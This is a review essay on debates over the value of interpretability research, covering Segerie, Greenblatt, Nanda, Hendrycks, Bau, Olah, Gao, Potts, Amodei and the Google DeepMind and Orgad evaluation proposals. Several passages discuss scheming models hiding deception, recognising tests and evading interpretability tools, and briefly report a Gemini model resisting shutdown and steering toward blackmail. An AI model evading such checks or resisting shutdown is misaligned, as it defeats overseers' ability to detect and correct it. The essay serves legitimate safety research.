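Many safety researchers want interpretability mainly for detecting deception, but Segerie thinks preventing it is more promising. He expects that the first AI systems capable of a dangerous plan will have to write out much of their reasoning, because they won't be able to work out the plan in a single pass through the network. People can read text much more easily than activations. Developers could keep the written reasoning readable, for instance by training models to reason in small steps and preventing hidden codes. Segerie therefore thinks developers should aim for models whose written reasoning people can monitor, rather than learn to decode opaque ones.

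This depends on models continuing to reason in readable text. Segerie gave a set of hypotheses to that effect a 60% chance of being true, while Fabien Roger, who formulated them, gave them 20%.

Segerie quoted the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger to show how hard it is to find deception inside a model. A model may not be thinking about seizing power when someone inspects it, even if it would seize power given the chance, just as a factory cleaning robot may have no plans for life in a jungle. Hubinger replied that the post had left out his view that the alternatives are even harder. A model doesn't have to write down its deception in a form people can recognise, and if developers penalise it for doing so, it may learn to hide the deception better. He hoped that interpretability would let developers select directly for the kinds of thinking they want.

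Hubinger's objection also applies to interpretability. As Segerie points out, training a model to satisfy an interpretability tool rewards any thoughts the tool fails to detect. Whether a method reads text or activations, developers can reduce this problem by keeping it out of training and using it only to check the trained model. The exchange is therefore a reason to develop both kinds of check, especially if they fail in different circumstances, but it doesn't establish that either should have priority.

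### How much of a model researchers must explain

In December 2023, Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, debated what an explanation would have to achieve before it helped with safety. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, were the sceptics. They discussed a score based on the model's loss, its average error in predicting text:

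$$\text{share explained} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{explained}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{full}}$ is the loss of the intact model. $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the loss after researchers replace the output of one part of the model with its average value, and $L_{\text{explained}}$ is the loss when they replace that output with the one their explanation predicts. A perfect explanation scores 100%.

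The sceptics' argument runs as follows:

1. Much of a language model's score comes from simple skills such as basic syntax. On this scale GPT-2 small, a weak model from 2019, is already most of the way to GPT-4.
2. By Greenblatt's rough calculation, an explanation that covers less than about 98% of GPT-4 reproduces only the performance of its predecessor, GPT-3.5.
3. The dangers come from abilities that weaker models lack.
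4. An explanation that scores 90% may therefore miss everything that matters for safety, and the bar should be about 99%.

Existing work fell far short of this. Nanda's best example was a component of GPT-2 small that makes the model less likely to copy earlier words. His students could explain 77% of its effect, but only 30–40% with a more specific explanation.

Nanda found the point about GPT-3.5 compelling but did not accept the 99% bar. He thought GPT-4's advantage came from a few crucial places where it succeeds and GPT-3.5 fails, so researchers might concentrate on those. He also suspected that replacing one part of a network disturbs the rest, which would make good explanations score too low. The sceptics suggested choosing a task that only the large model does well, then using an explanation of that model to bring a small one 80% of the way to the large model's performance. Success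 would be convincing because the small model's own abilities could not account for the gain. Nobody in the discussion was confident this would work.

Greenblatt also doubted that mechanistic work could rule out scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The scheming could be in whatever part remained unexplained, and even a complete explanation might be a huge program whose parts interact in unforeseen ways. Researchers would also struggle to validate their tools, because a scheming model they built for testing might be much easier to catch than one that arose naturally, or unfairly hard to catch if they had designed it to defeat the tools. He thought it unlikely that such evidence would ever lead him to lower his estimate of the odds of scheming by more than a factor of ten.

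A factor of ten would still be valuable. Someone who gives a model a 10% chance of scheming has odds of 1 to 9. Evidence of that strength would bring the odds to 1 to 90, a probability of about 1.1%. In general, for evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(\text{scheming}\mid E)}{P(\text{honest}\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid \text{scheming})}{P(E\mid \text{honest})} \times \frac{P(\text{scheming})}{P(\text{honest})}$$

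When a scheming model can recognise a test, the first ratio on the right is close to 1 for good behaviour. The activations could still provide evidence in those cases, even if researchers understood only part of the model. However, Greenblatt's factor of ten was an upper bound, and the real figure could be much closer to 1.

Finding evidence of scheming may be easier than ruling it out. Oliver Habryka, the fourth participant, suggested asking a model innocuous questions in artificial settings and watching for internal features connected with murder or deception. This would miss most deception but could give an early warning. Another participant answered that a simple probe would probably work better. Nanda agreed that a probe was the obvious first thing to try, though he would trust a sparse autoencoder feature somewhat more if he could find one. The case for independent evidence therefore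 supports looking inside models more clearly than working out their algorithms.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, suggested that partial results could rule things out if researchers found a small set of variables that almost completely determined some others. They could then ignore everything else, even without a full explanation. Shah replied that circuit research already tries to do this, and that the difficulty is reaching 99% with a small set.

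### The argument from complex systems

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that mechanistic researchers start at the wrong level, with neurons and circuits, and so are unlikely to end up with a useful account of what a model does. They reason that large networks are complex systems, in which countless weak interactions produce behaviour that no single part has, and that scientists usually study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists, for instance, do not forecast the weather by tracing every molecule. Hendrycks and Hiscott were responding partly to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted the field to speed up so that it would mature before AI advanced too far.

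The philosophers Kästner and Crook agree in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that studying an AI system piece by piece fails to show how it works as a whole. But the remedy they recommend is mechanistic interpretability, by which they mean combining several strategies from the life sciences to uncover how the system is organised. Cells are complex too, and biologists have explained many of their mechanisms without starting from subatomic particles. Complexity is therefore a better reason to choose the level of analysis carefully than to expect that no mechanism can be found.

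Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from size. A leading model's parameters fill terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph. An explanation that short would leave out unusual cases, which is often where the risks are. Greenblatt, commenting on Segerie's post, had estimated that a full explanation could be at most 1,000 times shorter than the model. For a trillion parameters, counting one bit for each and ten bits for each word, that gives

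$$\frac{10^{12}}{1000 \times 10} = 10^{8}\ \text{words}$$

or about 200,000 pages. Nobody could keep this in mind, but Greenblatt imagined people querying the explanation rather than reading it through. The size argument is strong against a summary of the whole model and much weaker against an answer to one question about it.

*The limited upside of interpretability*, an earlier post by Peter Park, argues that the most efficient way to predict what a complex agent will do is generally to run it in its actual environment. But that is the experiment people most want to avoid with an agent that might do something irreversible there.

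Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability has failed in practice, citing Google DeepMind's move away from sparse autoencoders and its 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In that study, researchers spent months identifying components involved in one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. This is good evidence that the work has been slow and its explanations incomplete, but it doesn't show that these problems must persist.

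Hendrycks and Hiscott propose representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to monitor or steer a model. This is still interpretability in the broad sense, and it is not clearly distinct from mechanistic interpretability. One reader described a small language model trained on Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, in which 13 of 15 features had almost no effect when removed. Three groups of features that were active together had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. The report is informal, but the reader used sparse autoencoders, a standard mechanistic tool, to find the kind of pattern that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying.

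### The risk of speeding up AI development

Some critics worry that interpretability is "dual-use", meaning it could help people build more powerful AI as well as safer AI. Segerie argues that a real understanding of how models represent information would suggest ways to make them faster or more capable. Companies would pursue these improvements first, because they can measure capability easily and have no comparable measure of safety. Since the world cannot coordinate to keep such findings secret, publishing them could do more harm than good.

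Interpretability research has sometimes helped to advance AI capabilities. Improved models followed the discovery of induction heads, and engineers have sped up language models with a technique very like the "logit lens", an interpretability method for reading a model's predictions at its intermediate layers. But Segerie's post also quotes a researcher who had come to take the risk more seriously, yet had seen only two papers that used interpretability results to make language models more capable, both from the same laboratory. Hendrycks, who is at least as sceptical of the field, judged in 2022 that it was having no effect on capabilities.

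The dual-use objection is also hard to reconcile with the claim that interpretability cannot work, because research that explains nothing is little help to anyone. A critic who holds both views must believe that modest understanding is enough to improve capabilities but that safety requires much more. Segerie's point about measurement gives some reason to believe this. However, Shah observed that the dual-use objection applies to any technique for building aligned models, so it can't show that interpretability is worse than other alignment work. It is a stronger reason to be careful about publishing particular results, or to prefer work on governance.

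### Where the next researcher would do most good

None of these critics wants to end interpretability research. Segerie thinks that some people should probably do it, and Hendrycks and Hiscott want to scale it down. Greenblatt called it a reasonable bet for some resources, and was willing to subsidise it for a time even where other methods worked better, provided that researchers eventually compared the two. They all argue that other safety research deserves priority, which doesn't require proving that interpretability must fail.

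Segerie cited training programmes as evidence of an imbalance. At ARENA, a course for people entering AI safety, 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 were on interpretability, and interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as others. Even Ngo agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing the field. But someone who had run the course replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering, and that he had chosen mechanistic work over a career in finance, not over other safety research. If many others were like him, cutting places in interpretability would not add an equal number of people to governance or robustness.

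Anyone who claims that other work deserves priority also needs to argue for that work. Segerie listed many alternatives, including technical work for AI regulation, benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and public outreach, but said he would not argue much for them. Ngo objected, and Segerie conceded that he had not yet made the positive case for governance work. His post therefore gives better reasons to doubt particular hopes for interpretability than to believe that the same people would be more useful in another field.

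Wiblin summarised Nanda's lowered ambitions for interpretability as a shift from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". While a small chance of solving the whole problem can justify a large effort without much comparison, a likely but moderate benefit must be weighed against what the same researchers could achieve in robustness, monitoring or governance.

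## The view that understanding is worth pursuing before its uses are known

Anyone who weighs interpretability against robustness or governance has to estimate what it will be good for. Some researchers think nobody can make that estimate yet. They see neural networks as a new phenomenon that science should explain, and they expect uses to follow from the explanation, as happened with electricity.

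### Bau's defence of curiosity

In late 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it was turning to "pragmatic interpretability", which means choosing problems that matter for safety and measuring progress on them. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) replied with a story about Venetian glass.

By 1600 the glassmakers of Murano were grinding clear glass into spectacles, a practical and very valuable use. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo heard about it the next year, built his own and increased the magnification from three-fold to twenty-fold. From a bell tower he showed Venetian senators ships that would not be visible to the naked eye for hours, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw moons around Jupiter. Bau counts these moons as the first direct evidence for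 Copernicus's view that the Earth is one planet among others.

Bau thinks AI has created a similar moment. Humans used to be the only example of rational thought, but now there is a second, which researchers can inspect down to each calculation. Old philosophical questions about belief and meaning might become scientific ones. Bau's lab also studies how to detect deception and how to help people learn from AI systems, and Bau ranks helping people learn as the lab's most important aim.

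A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he had long struggled with the great questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and edited the post. So even under this defence of curiosity, some questions deserve more attention than others.

The story also gives the other side some support. The senators could check Galileo's telescope by waiting for a ship he had seen through it to sail into plain view, and he knew that it worked before he aimed it at Jupiter. Interpretability researchers can seldom check their tools this way, so the story is a better argument for letting them choose their questions freely than for trusting untested tools.

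In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want to judge the field by the decisions its findings lead to, but they say they do not disagree with Bau. They ask only that researchers keep track of what their findings make possible, not that every project have an immediate use.

### Whether breakthroughs come from plans

Richard Ngo made a sharper complaint about the Google DeepMind post. The post had considered the team's theory of change (how the work would lead to a safer world), its comparative advantage and what might prove useful within ten years. Ngo thought this reasoning steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world before inventing them.

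Ngo also complained that many safety researchers had become "marginalist": they looked for small reductions in risk and no longer tried to solve the whole problem. Rohin Shah, who leads AI safety work at Google DeepMind, answered that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from marginal work, so anyone who thinks such work can succeed should lean towards it.

The two then narrowed their disagreement. Ngo regretted the word "marginalist" and said he wanted more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and would let people know in advance whether a safety method works. Shah replied that most progress also comes from what Ngo was calling engineering, which includes much ordinary academic science. Ngo did not deny that such work might reduce risk, but he thought this would take luck and that the work could also do harm. He named mechanistic interpretability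 as one of only two areas of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. Shah expected incremental work as a whole to reduce risk substantially.

Both can be right about history. Suppose a curiosity-driven project has a probability $p$ of producing a breakthrough of value $B$, while a planned project reliably produces something of value $b$. Curiosity is the better bet if

$$pB > b$$

The examples of Newton and Darwin show that $B$ can be enormous, but they don't help estimate $p$, because nobody keeps a list of the curious people whose work led nowhere. Shah's point that most progress is incremental doesn't determine $p$ either, since it may only reflect how many more people do incremental work. Neither side offered an estimate of $p$ for interpretability.

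Another participant in the discussion worried that curiosity had driven much of AI's development and so had helped create the danger. Ngo replied that early AI researchers were trying to understand thought, and that the field set this goal aside when deep learning let it pursue measurable scores. He admitted that such an account is easy to construct in hindsight.

### Olah's case for reverse engineering

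Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has done much to turn this curiosity into a research programme. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he says that if an alien organism with the abilities of neural networks landed on Earth, everyone would rush to find out how it worked.

Olah's answer to the alien is to study it as a natural scientist would, starting with parts small enough to understand thoroughly. In an image classifier, for instance, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars partly by checking whether wheel detectors are active below it. *Zoom In*, which Olah's team at OpenAI published in 2020, generalised from such cases to three claims:

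- Features are the basic units of neural networks.
- Connections between features form circuits that researchers can study.
- Similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

These are claims about how networks work, and experiments could count against any of them. None of them mentions a use.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, gives two practical reasons for the same programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). One is that a model's outward behaviour often fits more than one explanation, for example when the model might be scheming. Gao compares relying on behaviour to looking for a software bug by printing a few values at a time. A programmer who switches to a debugger, which displays the program's internal state, may discover several wrong assumptions at once.

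Gao's other reason is that future AI systems will probably look very different from current ones. A safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, whereas researchers who know why it works have some idea of which changes would break it. This is an advantage over methods tuned to today's models, but it depends on how general the findings are, because a circuit that exists in only one network would not help with the next.

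One reader doubted that the goal was attainable, both because a whole model is too detailed for anyone to hold in mind and because answering even one question perfectly would require showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the network undermines the answer. The reader also could not see what made the programme "ambitious" rather than pragmatic if Gao would settle for answers that are only more reliable than those of other methods. The reader still wanted most of this research to continue, partly because it might apply to very different systems.

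### Potts's replies to the sceptics

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, answered six sceptical claims in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, which he wrote for a meeting of researchers in August 2025.

The first claim is that nobody can understand such complex systems. Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to study than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. "Built" overstates this a little, since engineers design the training procedure and not the method that the network learns. But researchers can run the same network thousands of times and change a single number each time, which biologists cannot do with a cell.

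Others say engineers need results and can do without theory. Potts compares this to structural engineers saying they don't need models of wind shear. He thinks even people who would rather wait and see should hope somebody else is working on the theory. He goes too far in adding that deep causal theories "always" lead to new techniques and products. A third group defines interpretability as pure analysis, which excludes improving models, and Potts reasonably dismisses this as a matter of definition.

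Some sceptics appeal to the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods with more computing power always eventually beat systems that rely on human knowledge. Potts answers that analysis can also lead to simple, general methods. Early designs for representing word order in language models gave each position in a text its own code, which limited the length of text a model could handle. Researchers who studied the problem found schemes that worked on much longer texts, which larger models alone would not have achieved.

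The remaining two claims are that interpretability has not improved AI models and that it has not made them safer. Potts disputes the first of these with several examples, including the 2013 image classifier and the better language models that followed the discovery of induction heads. However, these two improvements may not have required the interpretability findings.

In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus made pictures of what the layers of a leading image classifier responded to. The pictures showed that the first layer was missing a range of patterns and sampled images too coarsely. Zeiler and Fergus reduced its filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and halved the spacing between them, and the classifier became more accurate. The pictures helped them choose which of many settings to change, which was valuable when each training run took days. But engineers routinely vary filter size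 and spacing, and would probably have found the same improvement later by searching patiently.

State-space models, a rival to the design behind most chatbots, read a text in order and carry forward a summary of fixed size. This makes it harder for them to copy text exactly, which is what induction heads do. Orgad and colleagues say induction heads directly influenced Mamba, a well-known state-space model. The designers of H3, an earlier one, tested models on an artificial task based on induction heads. Existing state-space models fell short on this task and on an older one, in which a model sees pairs of items and must recall the partner of one of them. The interpretability finding made the diagnosis more precise, but behavioural tests could probably have led designers in the same direction.

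Strict necessity is a harsh test, because someone else would eventually have made most discoveries in any science. The two cases are decent evidence that looking inside a model can help engineers improve it faster, but weaker evidence that it leads to improvements they could not reach otherwise.

Potts concedes most on safety, where he says he has no success story. His example is the extreme sycophancy, or flattery of users, in OpenAI's GPT-4o. People noticed it from the model's behaviour, informal analysis found the causes, and developers fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuit analysis to find or fix the problem. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on a massive amount of adversarial testing in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability,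 because he expects such tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

His definition of the field shifts between these two answers. When he defends its record on improving models, he counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability. Informal analysis also found the causes of GPT-4o's sycophancy, yet he treats that as a case where interpretability did not help. If informal analysis counts, the field has already contributed to safety, but if it doesn't, the field deserves less credit for better models.

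### Amodei's 2027 goal

Research driven by curiosity has no deadline, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set one for interpretability in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that many of the risks of AI come from people's ignorance of how it works. Nobody has caught a model "red-handed" thinking deceitfully in real use, so the debate about deception rests on theoretical arguments that some people find compelling and others laughable. Developers discover jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, only by trying them, and seeing inside the model might let them block whole classes at once. Opacity also keeps AI out of some uses, such as mortgage decisions that the law requires lenders to explain.

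Amodei's long-term aim is a "brain scan" that would probably reveal a wide range of faults in a leading model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan the model, train it further to treat the problem and scan it again, much as doctors use MRI. He acknowledged that although Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, it believed even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, it had found at most about 3%.

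He bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5–10 years, roughly 2030 to 2035, but he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He therefore urged other companies to invest more, and argued that export controls on chips could give researchers more time by preserving the lead of the US and its allies over China. Anthropic's own goal, that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, was considerably more ambitious than his bet.

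Progress towards the goal is hard to judge because Amodei did not define "reliably" or "most". The goal still looked distant in 2026, when Orgad and colleagues wrote that a related problem, showing that a model contains no dangerous mechanisms, was largely unsolved.

Missing the date would weaken Amodei's argument more than Bau's, whose questions about thought and meaning would be just as interesting in 2040. Amodei needs interpretability to mature before AI becomes too powerful, so the science could eventually succeed but too late for his purpose.

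### What would count as success or failure

Researchers who don't judge their work by its usefulness need another way to tell good work from bad. Olah and Jermyn argue in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that young sciences depend heavily on striking observations and only later develop good measurements. For example, biologists had to discover cells before doctors could count white blood cells.

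People who hold this view distrust scores that are adopted too early. Very different sets of data can share the same average, spread and correlation, so a single number may hide what matters. Some interpretability papers carefully measure a score that they claim tracks some property, but that claim is the weak point. Anthropic made this mistake when it tried a new way of training sparse autoencoders. The scores looked promising, and researchers realised that they were misleading only after examining the features.

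Olah and Jermyn look instead for what they call the "signal of structure", a pattern so complex that it can't be noise or a product of the measuring instrument, and so must reflect something in the object. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope in the 17th century, he needed no statistics to show that they were real, and he would have needed none even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull specimens. One sufficiently intricate pattern is enough to show that something is there, which partly answers the charge of cherry-picking.

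Seeing a pattern doesn't establish what it means. Saliency maps often look highly structured, but Olah and Jermyn point out that much of this structure comes from the photograph, not the network. They also warn that researchers can very easily fool themselves with qualitative work.

Successful predictions offer a firmer standard, especially when they surprise people. Researchers trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that its activations represented the state of the board. When they altered this representation, the network changed its moves to suit the altered board. Several theories of deep learning gave no reason to expect this. The finding has little practical value, but it is hard to dismiss as an explanation invented after the fact.

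Replication matters too. Amodei notes that Anthropic and others discovered in parallel that sparse autoencoders could find understandable features. Researchers can also check whether others build on a finding, as the designers of state-space models did with induction heads. Citation studies can measure this more broadly.

Gao thinks researchers can, in principle, measure full understanding of a model. They could replace the model's activations with those their explanations predict, or remove everything outside a proposed circuit, and check whether the model still performs as well. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest versions of these tests, so the field uses weaker ones. Gao would count a move to stronger tests as progress.

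There has been some progress by that measure. Researchers found a circuit in GPT-2 small for sentences about Mary and John that contained more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. Gao's team later explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team had trained new models specifically to be readable, and Gao only guesses that the technique would extend to existing models.

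*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, or to predict the effects of changing those activations. Success would be easy to measure and would not depend on any practical use. Accurate predictions would not show how much people had understood, so the post also suggests rewarding the assistant for claims that humans can test.

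Critics can still object that the view as a whole is impossible to refute, because its defenders can count any useful finding as support and say that the use of any other finding has yet to appear. Potts encourages researchers by listing fields that people once dismissed as irrelevant, such as number theory before modern encryption, but nobody can use a list of successes to predict which obscure fields will stay obscure. Gao concedes that full understanding might not be possible and justifies the attempt by the size of the potential benefit, an argument that no experiment could refute within a few years.

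The separate claims are easier to refute. If different networks turned out to solve the same problem in unrelated ways, the third claim in *Zoom In* would be false, and much of what researchers learned from one model would not apply to the next. If scores on Gao's strongest tests were still zero after another decade of serious work, that would be good evidence that the ambitious programme had stalled. Olah and Jermyn admit that even the idea of describing models in terms of features is still in dispute, four years after *Zoom In* made it the first claim. Such disputes are normal in a young science, but the field's youth will not explain them indefinitely, and none of its defenders has proposed a date by which the basic concepts should be settled.

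## The view that methods should be judged on outside tasks

Some researchers want to judge interpretability methods by how well they perform on tasks that matter for other reasons, such as finding a model's hidden goal or stopping it from learning an unwanted behavior. They argue that safety teams at AI companies have to make decisions about current models and can't wait the decades a science can take to settle its basic concepts. Casper proposed much the same standard in 2023. By the end of 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both moved in this direction.

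### Google DeepMind's method

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Google DeepMind team now chooses and checks its projects. The team mainly wants a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do, and it wants its research to be useful within about ten years. It gave up on complete reverse engineering partly because that work had progressed less than hoped. Newer models had also started to show behaviour worth investigating, including hints of scheming and an ability to notice when they were being tested.

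The team thinks it lost time by measuring the wrong thing. For much of 2024, it tried to make sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active features. Perfect reconstruction would have been a great success, but nobody could say what a slightly smaller error meant or how small the error had to be. The team learned more once it tried the autoencoders on practical tasks, and the results led it to cut back its work on them.

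A project now starts with a theory of change, from which the researchers derive a goal that they call a "North Star". This is a meaningful step towards safe AGI, and it usually concerns future models that nobody can study yet. They then look for a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. A project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, which members of the team supervised, had each of these elements:

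1. **Theory of change.** AI would be safer if developers had more control over fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.
2. **Goal.** Training data sometimes contain a misleading cue that developers can't realistically remove. A capable model might notice hints that it is in training, for instance. The goal is to control what the model learns even though the cue is still there.
3. **Proxy task.** Fine-tune a model on data in which every example contains a misleading cue, and stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data.

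Several ideas failed, including one that removed unwanted directions from the gradients, which determine how training adjusts each parameter. Casademunt and Juang eventually succeeded by removing directions for unwanted concepts from the activations during training. Their method can prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, misbehaves in unrelated situations.

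Nanda and colleagues judge a proxy task by whether success would make the researchers more confident that they had moved towards the goal. This requires success to be much more likely with a method that helps with the real problem than with one that doesn't. This is why it matters that every training example contained the cue. If some had lacked it, the model could have learned that the cue was irrelevant, and ordinary fine-tuning might have been enough. Lower reconstruction error fails the test because the team cannot name a goal that it would bring closer.

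A proxy task can also test understanding. Researchers who believe that a chatbot's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations can predict that removing this direction will make the chatbot comply with harmful requests, then test the prediction. Nanda and colleagues want such predictions to be about behaviour. They would give little weight to the claim that a feature is "causally meaningful" and seems to represent awareness of being tested. They would be more impressed if steering with a direction derived from prompts about testing made the model more likely to attempt blackmail.

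### An exploratory project from start to finish

In a focused project like the one on fine-tuning, researchers choose the proxy task first and use it to guide the work. In an exploratory project, they follow their curiosity and look for a proxy task afterwards to check what they think they have found. Nanda and colleagues consider exploratory projects harder to do well because researchers can spend months on an interesting problem without learning anything useful.

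As safeguards, they suggest that researchers start somewhere that looks useful for more than one reason and decide in advance how long to explore. Toy models and very small language models rarely qualify as starting points. The team aims for two weeks, pausing every few days to ask what the main idea is. Anyone who reaches the limit without a proxy task can extend it once, for another fixed period, and it helps to discuss the decision with someone outside the project.

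A study of reasoning models by Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin shows how this works. Reasoning models are language models given extra training to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Venhoff and Arcuschin wanted to know what this training adds to the original "base" model. Reasoning models were a good place to start because many leading models reason this way and standard interpretability techniques often fail on them.

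They began with a simple comparison. Both models read text that the reasoning model had written and predicted each next token (a word or part of a word). A standard measure of how much two such predictions differ is the KL divergence:

$$D_t = \sum_x p_t(x)\,\log\frac{p_t(x)}{q_t(x)}$$

Here $p_t(x)$ is the probability that the reasoning model gives to token $x$ at position $t$, and $q_t(x)$ is the base model's probability. $D_t$ is zero when the two models agree completely. Large differences were rare and came mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model was about to go back and reconsider. When the base model continued from "Wait", it backtracked fairly well.

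This suggested that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at choosing when to do it. The choice is difficult because backtracking too little leaves a model stuck, while backtracking too much makes it go round in circles. To test the idea, Venhoff and Arcuschin built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text, the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack, and a steering vector then made the base model backtrack. The proxy task was to recover as much of the reasoning model's performance as possible while using that model as little as possible, and the hybrid recovered a substantial part of that performance.

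If the extra training had mainly taught new skills, the hybrid would have gained little from telling the base model when to backtrack. The result is still ambiguous, because noticing a wrong step is already part of solving the problem, so the signals may have helped more than their simplicity suggests.

Venhoff and Arcuschin were offering an insight, not a method, so they had little need to show that KL divergence was the best way to compare the models. Nanda and colleagues hold new methods to a different standard. They want researchers to try prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning first, and to build something more complicated only when these fail. The team followed this advice when it investigated why a Gemini model sometimes resisted being shut down, and found the explanation without looking at the activations. The team welcomes a complicated method if it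 does better than the simpler ones, and would judge ambitious reverse engineering the same way.

The evidence for this way of working is mostly the team's own experience. Nanda and colleagues call their project histories "stylised", and nobody has compared similar groups working with and without proxy tasks. They also describe a successful team, Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, that uses objective tasks for a final check but finds them less helpful along the way. One of its projects began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, and the researchers spent a month or two without a definite goal. They then found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character, and could test whether holding it at a high value made the model harder to jailbreak. Nanda and colleagues accept that an early search for proxy tasks might have led nowhere. They attribute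 the group's success to good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers don't have.

### Actionability as a standard

Orgad and colleagues also think the field lacks evaluation criteria more than it lacks methods. They would judge research by its actionability, meaning whether its insights about a model guide actions towards some aim other than interpretability. They define an action as a decision that people would not otherwise have made. If a developer reads a circuit analysis and then retrains the model exactly as planned, the analysis has not led to an action. This condition is sensible but hard to check, even for their own examples. The designers of Mamba, for instance, might well have arrived at a similar model without knowing about induction heads.

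Actionability varies along two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely researchers specify the action, from a remark that their findings "could inform safety research" to full implementation details. Validation is how well they have shown that the action achieves something outside interpretability. Some researchers, for example, propose a detailed way to check a scientific model's predictions but never try it, so their work is high on concreteness and low on validation.

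A paper can be low on both concreteness and validation and still prove important. In 2021 Geva and colleagues described certain layers of a language model as a memory that stores values under keys, but did not recommend any action. Other researchers later used this idea to edit individual facts in a model by changing its parameters directly, a method that is both concrete and well tested. A reviewer in 2021 could not have known this would happen. It is therefore easier to judge the actionability of a whole line of research after several years than that of a new paper.

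Orgad and colleagues blame the shortage of actionable work partly on incentives. Conferences accept papers for novel methods alone, while reviewers may dismiss an application as "merely engineering". At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. This figure is hard to generalise from. The problem may be more common elsewhere, since these authors chose a workshop on the subject, but a single strict reviewer was also enough for a paper to count.

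Other barriers are technical. Many studies of language models examine only the prediction of a single next token, whereas people use these models to write long answers. Researchers often fail to compare their methods with ordinary alternatives. The methods also require specialist knowledge that most engineers don't have, and most of the methods require access to a model's parameters and activations. Companies keep these private for many of the most powerful models, which worry safety researchers most.

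The right evaluation depends on what kind of action the research is supposed to support:

| Action | Example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a model's behaviour | Removing harmful training examples | Whether the method beats prompting or fine-tuning, has the predicted effect, works in other models and leaves unrelated abilities intact |
| Using a model's outputs | A doctor deciding whether to override a diagnosis | Whether people decide better or faster, understand the explanation and get a similar one when they repeat the query |
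| Shaping future practice | A regulator auditing a model | Whether the method makes oversight feasible for non-specialists, and cheaper than a blunt measure such as pausing deployment |

The first row already has some good examples. Agia and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model, to find demonstrations that were making a robot perform worse. The researchers matched or beat the best existing results with 33% of the original training data.

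Orgad and colleagues turn their criteria into a checklist for researchers:

1. Define the problem that the work should eventually help to solve.
2. Identify who would act on the findings.
3. Propose specific actions.
4. Carry out the action where possible and measure its effects.
5. Use large models and realistic data.
6. Check that the method beats standard baselines, works in other settings, leaves unrelated abilities intact and gives its audience useful explanations.

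Academic researchers will find the fifth item difficult, since they lack access to many of the largest models. The checklist also does not specify how much a missing item should count against a paper. Orgad and colleagues describe exploratory work as essential to the field, so they apparently do not require every paper to satisfy all six items.

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind give priority to making AGI safe, while Orgad and colleagues want a broader standard centred on the people who use AI, which would include better performance as well as safety. A method that helped radiologists find more tumours would succeed by the broader standard. The Google DeepMind team would call this applied interpretability and value it mainly for what it taught them about safety. Improving performance also raises Segerie's dual-use worry.

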